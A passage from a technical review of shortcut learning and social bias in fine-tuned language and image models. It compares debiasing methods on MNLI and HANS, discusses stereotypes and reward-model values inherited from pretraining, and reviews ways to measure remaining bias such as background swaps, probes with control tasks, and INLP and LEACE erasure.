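Later comparisons support the view that the effect depends on the method. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports that, on MNLI, every debiasing method it tested except its own, DCT, made several shortcuts easier to extract. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, repeated the measurement with nine earlier methods and their own, InterpoLL. InterpoLL takes each training pair that follows the shortcut and mixes in features from a pair with the same label that does not follow it. The table shows some of their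 results.

| Method | HANS | Compression, overlap | Compression, negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.4% | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Product of experts | 69.7% | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Confidence regularisation | 71.9% | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Group DRO | 72.5% | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | 72.3% | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| InterpoLL | 75.6% | 2.7 | 2.5 |

Last-layer retraining gained about 10 points on HANS with almost no change in compression, as expected, since it does not change the encoder. InterpoLL had the lowest compression, but it differed from ordinary fine-tuning by no more than the variation between runs. Its features probably still contain the shortcut, even though its answers improved the most.

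Researchers could test the loss-based explanation by applying product of experts twice, once with a biased model that detects overlap and once with one that detects only negation. If overlap became easier to extract only in the first case, the loss would be the likely cause. If it became easier to extract in both, a general change in the features would be more plausible.

### Checking reliance by editing sentences

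Ravuru and Srivastava changed the sentences because a probe can't show whether a model uses a shortcut. In UNMASK, a language model proposes possible shortcuts as short computer programs, such as a test for negative words in the hypothesis. Ten remained for MNLI after statistical checks. Another language model then rewrote sentence pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and the researchers measured how the classifier's probability for the label associated with that pattern changed.

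Removing high word overlap lowered BERT's probability of entailment by 11 to 15 percentage points, depending on the definition of overlap. Removing negative words lowered its probability of contradiction by about 8 points. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The three that affected only BERT all involved words such as "no" or "never" and predicted contradiction. This suggests pretraining can change which shortcuts a model learns from the same labelled data, although RoBERTa still relied on overlap and simple negation.

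The tenth pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had the strongest association with contradiction. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model exploited it. But removing it changed the probability by 7.4 points on average, almost as much as removing negation. Because the pattern appeared in only 1% of contradictions, the test may have had too few examples to detect a real effect.

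In a check of 100 accepted edits, only 94 kept the correct label. An edit can also change other properties of a sentence, and it often removes several shortcuts at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each shortcut.

Ravuru and Srivastava then compared debiasing methods over three runs. With ordinary fine-tuning, BERT scored 52.4% on HANS and RoBERTa scored 74.5%. Product of experts raised these scores to 63.8% and 78.0%, and a version that also reweighted the groups reached 65.0% and 78.6%. RoBERTa without debiasing therefore scored well above BERT with the best debiasing method. BERT's best score was also only 2.5 points above the 62.5% that Tu and colleagues got by fine-tuning for longer, so part of the reported gain could come from a weak baseline.

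LEACE deletes the shortcut from a model's features by removing the directions a linear probe could use to detect it. This lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points. The deleted directions probably also held information that the task needs, much as removing a text direction from CLIP can remove information about the bird in an image.

Last-layer retraining did no better than ordinary training on inference in this study, whereas Korakakis and colleagues found a large gain. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a new final layer can't reweight patterns spread over three classes, but Korakakis and colleagues' result shows that it sometimes can. The studies may disagree because they defined their groups differently.

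The ranking also changed with the task. On toxic comment detection, last-layer retraining was the best method for both encoders, and RoBERTa had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT before debiasing (55.7% against 59.0%). More pretraining text had reduced reliance on word overlap, but not on mentions of social groups.

### Shortcuts based on a text's subject

Some shortcuts involve a text's topic rather than particular words. In *CURE*, Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied sentiment classifiers trained on reviews where topics such as food appeared more often with one label. They used GPT-4o to label the topics and tested the classifiers on reviews with balanced topics.

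CURE keeps the language model frozen and trains a small network on top of it so that a subject classifier can no longer tell the subjects apart, but a second network can still reconstruct the original features. Without the reconstruction requirement, the first network could succeed by discarding nearly everything. A further layer then brings the original features closer to the filtered ones before the sentiment classifier uses them.

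| Encoder | IMDB, biased subjects | IMDB, balanced subjects | Balanced subjects, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 84.0% | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| MPNet | 87.3% | 79.3% | 81.5% |
| RoBERTa | 88.5% | 78.8% | 83.5% |

Before debiasing, RoBERTa was the most accurate model on reviews with the training bias and the least accurate on reviews without it. This differs from HANS, where RoBERTa was more robust than BERT. A stronger language model may be better at recognising the subject of a review, which is a problem when the subject predicts the label.

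CURE's results show that a frozen encoder can support a less biased classifier, but CURE may not have removed the subject from the features. Its filter is trained against only one classifier, so a newly trained probe might still recover the subject.

### Smaller copies and generative models

Developers often train a small "student" model to copy the predictions of a larger "teacher". In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) found that students of debiased BERT and T5 models were usually less robust than their teachers, and that larger teachers did not reliably help. Some of this loss reflects the students' smaller size. But models of the same size trained with the same debiasing method but no teacher did about as well as the students on the difficult test sets, so copying a debiased model's predictions added little robustness.

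The available comparison of generative models on HANS mostly covers older ones. Korakakis and colleagues report that GPT-2 medium, which was pretrained on next-word prediction, scored 61.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, while BERT-large, which has about as many parameters, scored 73.8%. Debiasing with InterpoLL raised the scores to 67.8% and 78.2%, leaving most of the gap. The models also differ in architecture and pretraining text, and GPT-2 may have had weaker features for comparing sentences rather than a stronger bias.

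Newer generative models can also be sensitive to shortcuts in their fine-tuning data. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) tested Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on following instructions, a different task from sentence inference. With DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, average accuracy on one task fell from 40.1% when 10% of the training data contained the shortcut to 37.1% when 90% did. At 90%, supervised fine-tuning on example answers reached 32.9%, and the 70-billion-parameter model (31.4%) did slightly worse than the smallest (33.8%). Using a larger pretrained model therefore did not help in that setting, although the difference between the two sizes is small.

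## Stereotypes and values carried from text pretraining

Language models learn stereotypes from unlabelled text, for example that surgeons are men. A stereotype is a different kind of bias from a shortcut because it links a group of people to a trait, and a model can learn it before anyone has defined a task or a label. The two can overlap, as when a classifier predicts occupations from biographies and most of the surgeons in its training data are men, which makes gender a shortcut for the label. Fine-tuning may keep or overwrite either kind of association from pretraining.

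Whether a pretrained association persists after fine-tuning seems to depend mainly on whether the fine-tuning data bear on it. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found that a task's labelled data explained more of a classifier's bias than the pretrained model's stereotypes did. Recent studies of models fine-tuned on more general data found differences that lasted.

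### Changing a model's stereotypes before fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on two tasks. The first was to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from an online biography without pronouns, using more than 400,000 biographies. The second was to detect toxic comments, using just under 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

For each occupation y, they measured the classifier's bias as

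$$\mathrm{TPB}_y=\frac{P(\hat Y=y\mid \text{she/her},\,Y=y)}{P(\hat Y=y\mid \text{he/him},\,Y=y)}$$

where Y is the true occupation and Ŷ the predicted one. A value of 1 means that the classifier recognises women and men in that occupation equally often. For surgeons, it was about 0.77. On the toxicity task, they measured how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim". (The printed formula describes missed toxic comments instead, but the text and figures refer to false alarms.)

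They also scored the stereotypes in RoBERTa before fine-tuning. For occupations, they compared the probabilities of "she" and "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse". For identity terms, they measured how negative RoBERTa's predicted words were in sentences about people from each group.

They then altered the pretrained model and fine-tuned it as before. In some runs they replaced all its weights with random ones, and in others they added noise to its word embeddings. They also applied SentDebias, which estimates the directions that encode gender and subtracts them from the embeddings. The table shows the correlation between each altered model's bias and the unaltered model's bias across occupations or identity terms.

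| Change | Occupation, before fine-tuning | Occupation, after | Toxicity, before fine-tuning | Toxicity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| SentDebias, 50 times normal strength | 0.87 | 0.96 | Not tested | Not tested |

A network with random weights starts with none of RoBERTa's stereotypes, but after fine-tuning on labelled biographies, its bias across occupations was almost the same as fine-tuned RoBERTa's. The biographies alone were therefore enough to produce this pattern of bias.

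A high correlation shows that the same occupations have the most bias, but not that the bias is equally large. On the toxicity task, random weights and noise modestly reduced the typical bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink. The classifier trained from random weights was only 67.4% accurate on that task, compared with 94.3% for the pretrained one, so the comparison is partly between a good classifier and a poor one.

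### How much the pretrained model and the labelled data explain

To compare the two sources of bias, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression. For occupations it was

$$\log \mathrm{TPB}_y=\beta_0+\beta_1\,(\text{stereotype score for }y)+\beta_2\,(\text{share of she/her biographies in }y)+\ldots$$

where the remaining terms adjust for the wording of the test sentences. For toxicity, the second variable was the share of comments mentioning a term that were toxic. The table shows how much of the variation in the fine-tuned model's bias the regression explained, for RoBERTa without any alterations.

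| Task | Pretrained stereotypes only | With fine-tuning data added |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 3.1% | 50.0% |
| Toxicity | 7.3% | 29.2% |

The fine-tuning data added 47 percentage points on one task and about 22 on the other. Much of the bias remained unexplained, especially for toxicity.

The 3.1% figure probably understates the role of pretraining, because the regression used a separate stereotype score for each test sentence, and scores from single sentences are noisy. Across the 28 occupations, the correlation between stereotype and classifier bias was 0.43, which corresponds to about 18% of the variation. For toxicity, a check with a different stereotype measure and one observation per identity term gave results close to the original ones (8% and 27%).

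Steed and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning data account for most of the correlation between a pretrained model's stereotypes and the bias of the final classifier. Both kinds of data come from the same culture, so both can associate nurses with women. Their results for occupations support this conclusion, since the coefficient for stereotypes fell from 0.043 to −0.068 once the regression included the share of she/her biographies. For toxicity, however, the coefficient hardly changed (0.569 before the controls and 0.591 after), so the association with pretraining remained even though the fine-tuning data explained additional bias.

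### When the fine-tuning data don't mention a group

Steed and colleagues next balanced the she/her and he/him biographies within each occupation in the fine-tuning data. This had little effect on RoBERTa, whose pattern of bias still had a correlation of 0.94 with the original. They point out that resampling changes the number of biographies of each kind, but not how they describe people. In Wang and Russakovsky's image experiments, by contrast, similar changes removed most of the bias.

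On the toxicity task, researchers removed every comment that mentioned an identity term from the fine-tuning data. The pattern of bias remained when fine-tuning started from RoBERTa's weights (a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern) but disappeared when it started from random weights (0.09). RoBERTa must therefore have brought information about these terms from pretraining, and the remaining comments did not correct it. The yellow-square bias persisted in image models for the same reason.

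This does not show that the information was a stereotype. A network with random weights has no information about a word that never appears in its training data, so it has no basis for a consistent bias against that word. RoBERTa may have learned from the web that "gay" often appears in insults, as Steed and colleagues suggest, but it may also have treated the term like related words in the toxic comments that remained.

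Some debiasing done before the final task does seem to carry over to it. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that fine-tuning a language model on one or more tasks with a debiasing objective can reduce its bias on a new task, even when the classification layer is replaced and the model is fine-tuned on the new task without debiasing. Unlike SentDebias, this method trains the model to make less biased predictions on a related task, which may be why more of the effect remains after fine-tuning.

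### Bias scores for pretrained models

Many debiasing papers measure success by scoring the stereotypes in the language model itself, without testing it on a task. The best-known score is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It takes two sets of words to compare, such as career words X and family words Y, and two sets that represent groups, such as male words A and female words B. The association of a word w is

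$$s(w)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

and the score is the average association of the words in X minus the average for Y, divided by the standard deviation of the associations. If career words averaged 0.08, family words −0.04 and the standard deviation were 0.08, the score would be 1.5.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether such scores predict bias on tasks. They used word2vec and fastText, older methods that give each word a single vector. They made the vectors more or less biased, then trained systems on them to detect hate speech or to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Across hundreds of trained models, they found no consistent relation between the scores and task bias. WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with bias on the pronoun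 task for word2vec vectors, but not for fastText vectors. For hate speech in English, the correlation with recall gaps was positive with one way of changing the vectors and negative with another.

Part of the problem is that the score and the task often measure different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) recalculated the scores with words from each task's own bias test. The correlations became moderate to high for the pronoun task but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even when the WEAT score was zero, F1 on the pronoun task still differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

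The choice of text matters for newer models too. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a score that had correlated strongly with bias on a task when both came from the same dataset. The correlation almost disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the score came from a different dataset.

Unlike fine-tuning, prompting adapts a model through instructions in its input and leaves its weights unchanged. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) found a strong correlation between a model's original gender bias and its bias when prompted, even when it was prompted to be fair. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) also reports that pretrained biases can carry over to tasks through prompting, and warns that fine-tuning results could make those biases seem irrelevant. These biases can come from the pretraining text. *How far can bias go?* (2024) found that imbalances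 in how pretraining data represent groups influenced a model's behaviour and that the model amplified them.

### RobustDebias and its three scores

A better bias score for a language model is therefore weak evidence that a classifier built from it will be less biased. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that a bias score can change while behaviour on the task stays the same, and that different bias measures can give conflicting results.

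*Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) presents RobustDebias, a method that continues training BERT-type models to fill in hidden words, using sentences that mention different groups of people. A small autoencoder sorts the sentences into clusters, and a variation on group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) concentrates the loss on the sentences the model predicts worst within each cluster.

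Gandhi and colleagues measure bias with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which score how often a model prefers stereotypical language to an alternative, and with SEAT, which extends WEAT to sentences. The table compares RobustDebias with ordinary training on the same set of about 157,000 sentences covering gender, race and religion.

| Score (unbiased value) | BERT, ordinary | BERT, RobustDebias | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, RobustDebias |
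|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, all groups (50%) | 59.2% | 52.3% | 65.1% | 54.9% |
| CrowS-Pairs, race (50%) | 62.4% | 56.7% | 65.8% | 54.3% |
| SEAT, race (0) | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Most of the scores improve, but the results for racial bias in RoBERTa depend on the measure. CrowS-Pairs shows a clear bias after ordinary training that RobustDebias mostly removed, while SEAT shows little bias to begin with and no improvement. Each result also comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods may be noise.

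Gandhi and colleagues argue that reducing bias in the embeddings prevents it from spreading to later tasks. SentDebias is a counterexample because it lowered RoBERTa's stereotype scores but left the occupation classifier's bias almost unchanged. Fine-tuning RobustDebias models on the biographies and the Wikipedia comments, without further debiasing, would directly test their claim.

### Swapping instruction data between two models

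Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested models for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. One example is anchoring, where an irrelevant number in a question influences the answer. For each bias, they compared a model's answers to a neutral prompt and to one designed to trigger the bias, and gave a score from −1 to 1.

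To separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning, researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions with example answers, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three random seeds for each combination. If the instruction data caused the biases, models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have similar bias scores. If pretraining did, scores should instead be similar among models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

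They represented each model by its 32 scores and used the silhouette score to measure how well the models formed groups. For model i, it is

$$S_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

where a<sub>i</sub> is its average distance to models in its own group and b<sub>i</sub> its average distance to models in the other group. A score of 1 means perfectly separate groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap.

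| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Same instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Pretraining had a modest effect, though a larger one than instruction data. Models built on different pretrained models were about 12% further apart than those built on the same one, compared with 4% for different instruction data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned showed the same pattern, so it doesn't seem to depend on Itzhak and colleagues' use of LoRA.

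This experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining text. OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and training objective as well as in their text, and any of these differences could explain the result.

Some of the biases were hardly visible before fine-tuning. One was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03 before instruction tuning, but the versions instruction-tuned by their developers scored −0.32 and 0.50. After the swap, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones. Pretraining seems to have influenced how the models responded to fine-tuning, which the pretrained models' scores alone would not have shown.

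Itzhak and colleagues cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match Tulu-2 and did not vary the amount further, so their results don't show whether more instruction data would remove the difference.

### Values in reward models

A reward model is a language model that developers train on people's choices between answers, so that it can score new answers and guide the training of a chatbot. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y<sup>+</sup> and a rejected answer y<sup>−</sup>, the usual loss is

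$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\left(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\right)$$

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. For 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they ranked every word in each model's vocabulary by its score as an answer. Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about agency, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about communion, such as "love". The difference was 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a medium effect. The result shows that the base model influences the scores. It doesn't show that either family has the wrong values, because such questions have no correct answer.

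The ten models also differed in their preference data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed only during about the first third of training. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, and overcoming it seemed to take roughly 100,000 comparisons.

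That number may not apply to other models. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from both Llama and Gemma reward models after 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models from other developers, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text.

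These experiments started from instruction-tuned models, so they do not separate pretraining from instruction tuning. But the difference was already there in the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma, which assigned higher probabilities to the same kinds of words. Christian and colleagues also compared the two families' instruction-tuned models directly, with a score for each word:

$$\tfrac12(p+q)(\log q-\log p)$$

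where p is Gemma's probability for the word and q is Llama's. "Freedom" scored higher than "love" in all 21 pairings of models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The table puts the main results together. The entries on relevance are judgements based on what each dataset contains.

| Study | Association | Fine-tuning data | Relevance to the association | Influence of pretraining afterwards |
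|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steed and colleagues | Gender and occupation | Over 400,000 biographies | Direct | Small |
| Steed and colleagues | Identity terms and toxicity | Comments without those terms | None | Persists |
| *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer* | Gender stereotypes | None (prompting) | None | Strong |
| Itzhak and colleagues | 32 cognitive biases | About 350,000 instruction examples | Mostly indirect | Persists, modest |
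| Christian and colleagues, Llama and Gemma | Agency and communion | 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons | Partial | Narrows with more data |
| Christian and colleagues, Qwen | Agency and communion | 100,000 comparisons | Partial | Persists |

The amount of data can't explain the pattern alone. Itzhak and colleagues used over three times as many examples as in the largest of Christian and colleagues' own runs, but the influence of pretraining remained. The data's relevance to the bias or value in question explains more. Every labelled biography of a surgeon affects how a classifier recognises surgeons, so training on the task can replace what the model learned before, but training on general instructions rarely penalises anchoring. A reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two answers, so a comparison of two pieces of computer code may do little to change how it ranks "freedom"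 and "love". More preference data probably help partly because they include more comparisons that involve such values.

The effect of pretraining also depends on the kind of bias. An occupation classifier learns mostly from labelled data, in which every biography has a correct label. Questions about the greatest thing in the world have no correct label, so preferences from pretraining can influence the answers more.

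The studies also varied pretraining in different ways. Steed and colleagues altered or removed the weights of a single model. Itzhak and colleagues compared models from different developers, as did Christian and colleagues, but such models differ in much more than their stereotypes or values. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different collections of text instead, but judged it too expensive.

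## Measuring the bias left after debiasing

Suppose developers pretrain an encoder without labels on images with the Waterbirds correlation between bird type and background. They fine-tune it as a bird classifier, then debias it by retraining its last layer on balanced groups. They want to know how much the classifier still relies on backgrounds, and how much of that reliance comes from pretraining.

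The most direct way to test whether a debiased bird classifier still relies on the background is to change the background and check whether the prediction changes. Group accuracies, probes and erasure tests are useful but harder to interpret. None of these tests can show where the remaining bias came from if they are run on only one model. Finding the source requires a comparison with a second encoder that was pretrained on different data and debiased in the same way.

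| Test | What a positive result suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Group accuracies | The model does worse when the background misleads | Those birds may be harder to recognise anyway |
| Changed backgrounds | Predictions depend on the background | Editing can leave other traces in the image |
| Linear probe | The features contain the background | The classifier may not use it |
| Erasure | Predictions depend on the deleted directions | These directions may also describe the bird |
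| Search for unnamed shortcuts | The model often fails on a certain kind of image | The pattern may be due to chance |

### Group accuracies and gaps

Suppose the debiased classifier gets the following results on 2,000 test images. The figures are invented.

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 1,300 | 1,222 | 94.0% |
| Landbird on water | 120 | 102 | 85.0% |
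| Waterbird on land | 80 | 58 | 72.5% |
| Waterbird on water | 500 | 434 | 86.8% |

Worst-group accuracy is 72.5%, group-balanced accuracy is 84.6% and ordinary accuracy is 90.8%.

The size of the gap also depends on how it is defined. The classifier is right on 92% of bias-aligned images and 80% of bias-conflicting ones, a gap of 12 points. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) subtracts worst-group accuracy from average accuracy, which would give a gap of 18.3 points for the same model.

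A gap doesn't prove that the model relies on the background, since the waterbirds on land might be smaller or partly hidden. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, address this with a reference classifier that cannot learn the shortcut, because all its training images have the same shortcut value. Their spuriousness score for a model f is

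$$\psi(f)=\left|1-\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_f(\text{bias-conflicting})}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}(\text{bias-conflicting})}\right|$$

If the reference classifier were right on 88% of the bias-conflicting images, the score would be 1 − 80/88, or 0.09. The score is reliable only if the reference classifier is accurate. Waterbirds has so few training images of waterbirds on land that a classifier trained only on land backgrounds might be poor at recognising waterbirds. The score would then understate the debiased model's reliance on backgrounds.

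### Changing only the background

Waterbirds images are composites, so researchers can paste the same bird onto a land background and a water background. For n birds, the average effect of the background is

$$B=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[p(\text{waterbird}\mid \text{bird}_i\text{ on water})-p(\text{waterbird}\mid \text{bird}_i\text{ on land})\right]$$

If the model gives a duck a waterbird probability of 0.90 on a lake and 0.70 in a forest, that duck contributes 0.20. Because the test compares each bird with itself, differences in difficulty between birds can't explain the result. Every test bird also appears in one bias-conflicting image, so the test doesn't depend on a few rare examples.

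A background-swap test needs a control for the editing. Suppose moving 1,000 birds from land to water changes 70 predictions, but moving them to a different land background changes 30. Some of the 70 changes are then probably due to the new background image or the edges of the pasted bird. Salman and colleagues' attack success rate needs a control for the same reason.

Kumar and colleagues ran this kind of test on artificial text, where they could change a sentence's length without changing its label. The resulting change in the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the spuriousness score, so group accuracy can be a reasonable substitute when researchers can't edit the text this way.

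Researchers need a rule for deciding when a small average change shows that a model uses a shortcut. In their sentence-editing test, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that it does only if removing the shortcut lowers the probability of the associated label and the drop exceeds a minimum size and is statistically significant in a paired t-test. The same rule would work for tests that paste birds onto different backgrounds, but the result would cover only the backgrounds that researchers chose.

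### Probes and control tasks

A linear probe could test whether the debiased classifier's features still encode the background. They probably do, because last-layer retraining doesn't change the encoder. But if bird type matches background in 95% of the images, a probe that recognised only bird type would still predict the background with 95% accuracy. The probe's training and test sets should therefore each contain equal numbers of images from every group.

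Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, propose a further check for probes of language models. They give each word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising words. They then calculate

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

In part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on a control task with arbitrary labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about the features, since it could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as the real ones.

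In bird photographs, species can play a role similar to that of words in text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes language models' internal states at different positions in their reasoning. In one control, it shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe can learn only how common each label is there. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for another. An equivalent control for birds would shuffle the background labels among images of the same species. If a probe trained on the real labels beat that control, it would be using more than the species.

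Selectivity is less reliable for comparing encoders. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the features came from a random model, so control accuracy depends on the features as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects to choosing probes by selectivity, because this favours simple probes that may miss information. Reporting both a linear and a nonlinear probe, each with its control, makes sense for the bird classifier. Description length, which Mendelson and Belinkov used for sentence inference, also measures how easily a probe learns the shortcut.

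### Deleting the background from the features

Erasure tests check whether predictions change when the background can no longer be read from the features. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe, removes the probe's direction from the features, and repeats until a new probe does no better than always choosing the most common label. It removes each direction with the same formula that RoboShot uses for a text direction.

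In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They deleted a property from BERT's features and measured the change in word prediction. As one control, they deleted as many random directions as INLP had removed. As another, they gave the model the deleted property as an extra input and retrained the layers that follow. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property can explain most of the damage.

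| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction, original | Property deleted | Random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |

A probe could identify phrase starts with accuracy well above the baseline, but deleting that information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of deletion (p = 0.871).

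In the results above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. The disagreement is smaller when the word is hidden, as in BERT's pretraining. Deleting phrase starts then lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.5%. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase starts when it has to work out a word from context.

INLP can delete far more than the intended property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the experiment with two more precise methods. Mean projection removes the direction between the average features of one class and those of all the others. LEACE also uses class averages, but accounts for how the features vary together. The table shows word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before any deletion.

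| Method | Detailed part of speech deleted | Random control | Broad part of speech deleted | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 14.6% | 4.9% | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 65.4% | 93.9% | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 71.0% | 94.0% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For detailed parts of speech, INLP removed 765 of the 768 dimensions in BERT-base's vectors. Deleting random directions did more damage than INLP, so the INLP result isn't evidence that BERT used part-of-speech information. Mean projection and LEACE each removed only 45 directions, and deleting 45 random directions did almost no harm.

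### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can detect a property if, and only if, the average feature vector is the same for every value of that property. For features X and background labels Z, its formula is

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\left(x-\mathbb E[X]\right),\qquad W=\left(\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2}\right)^{+}$$

where Σ<sub>XX</sub> is the covariance matrix of the features, the plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, and P projects onto the directions in WΣ<sub>XZ</sub>, with Σ<sub>XZ</sub> the covariance between features and labels. W rescales the features so that they vary equally in every direction. The method then removes the part that is correlated with the background and reverses the rescaling. Among all linear edits that achieve this, it changes the features the least.

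A nonlinear classifier may still detect the background. Suppose one feature is 0 for every water image, and −1 or 1 equally often for land images. Both averages are 0, so no linear classifier can perfectly separate land from water using this feature, but the rule "land if the value isn't 0" is always right.

A different problem arises if the data used for erasure are biased. Let each image have a bird coordinate (1 for waterbirds, −1 for landbirds) and a background coordinate (1 for water, −1 for land), with equal numbers of each kind of bird and a 95% correlation. The average water image is then at (0.9, 1), because 95% of the birds on water are waterbirds. In this example, LEACE subtracts the background value times (0.9, 1):

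- A waterbird on water moves from (1, 1) to (0.1, 0).
- A waterbird on land moves from (1, −1) to (1.9, 0).

The procedure removes the background coordinate, but it also removes 90% of the bird signal in the bias-aligned image. If the groups were the same size, the average water image would be at (0, 1), and the same procedure would leave the bird coordinate unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues demonstrated a similar failure with INLP. They trained sentence-inference classifiers on data with only one value of the negation shortcut, so negation could not help them predict the label. INLP still reduced their accuracy to chance whenever negation was correlated with the label in the data used for erasure. In their artificial text task, stopping INLP early could make a classifier more dependent on the shortcut.

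The bird classifier therefore needs the same check. Researchers could apply the erasure method to a reference classifier trained on a single background, and its accuracy should hardly change. If the debiased classifier relies on the background, erasure should raise its accuracy on bias-conflicting images and may lower it on bias-aligned ones. If accuracy drops on both, the method may just have deleted information about the birds.

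### Looking for shortcuts nobody named

The tests so far require someone to suspect the background. Slice discovery instead searches a model's errors for groups of similar images. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that first predict a list of named concepts, such as "dark skin", and then predict the class from those concepts. It finds the concepts that most affect the model's wrong answers, clusters the misclassified images by them, and reports which concepts define each cluster. The explanation comes from the model's own predictions, but the bird classifier would first need such a concept layer, and the method could not name a shortcut missing from the list.

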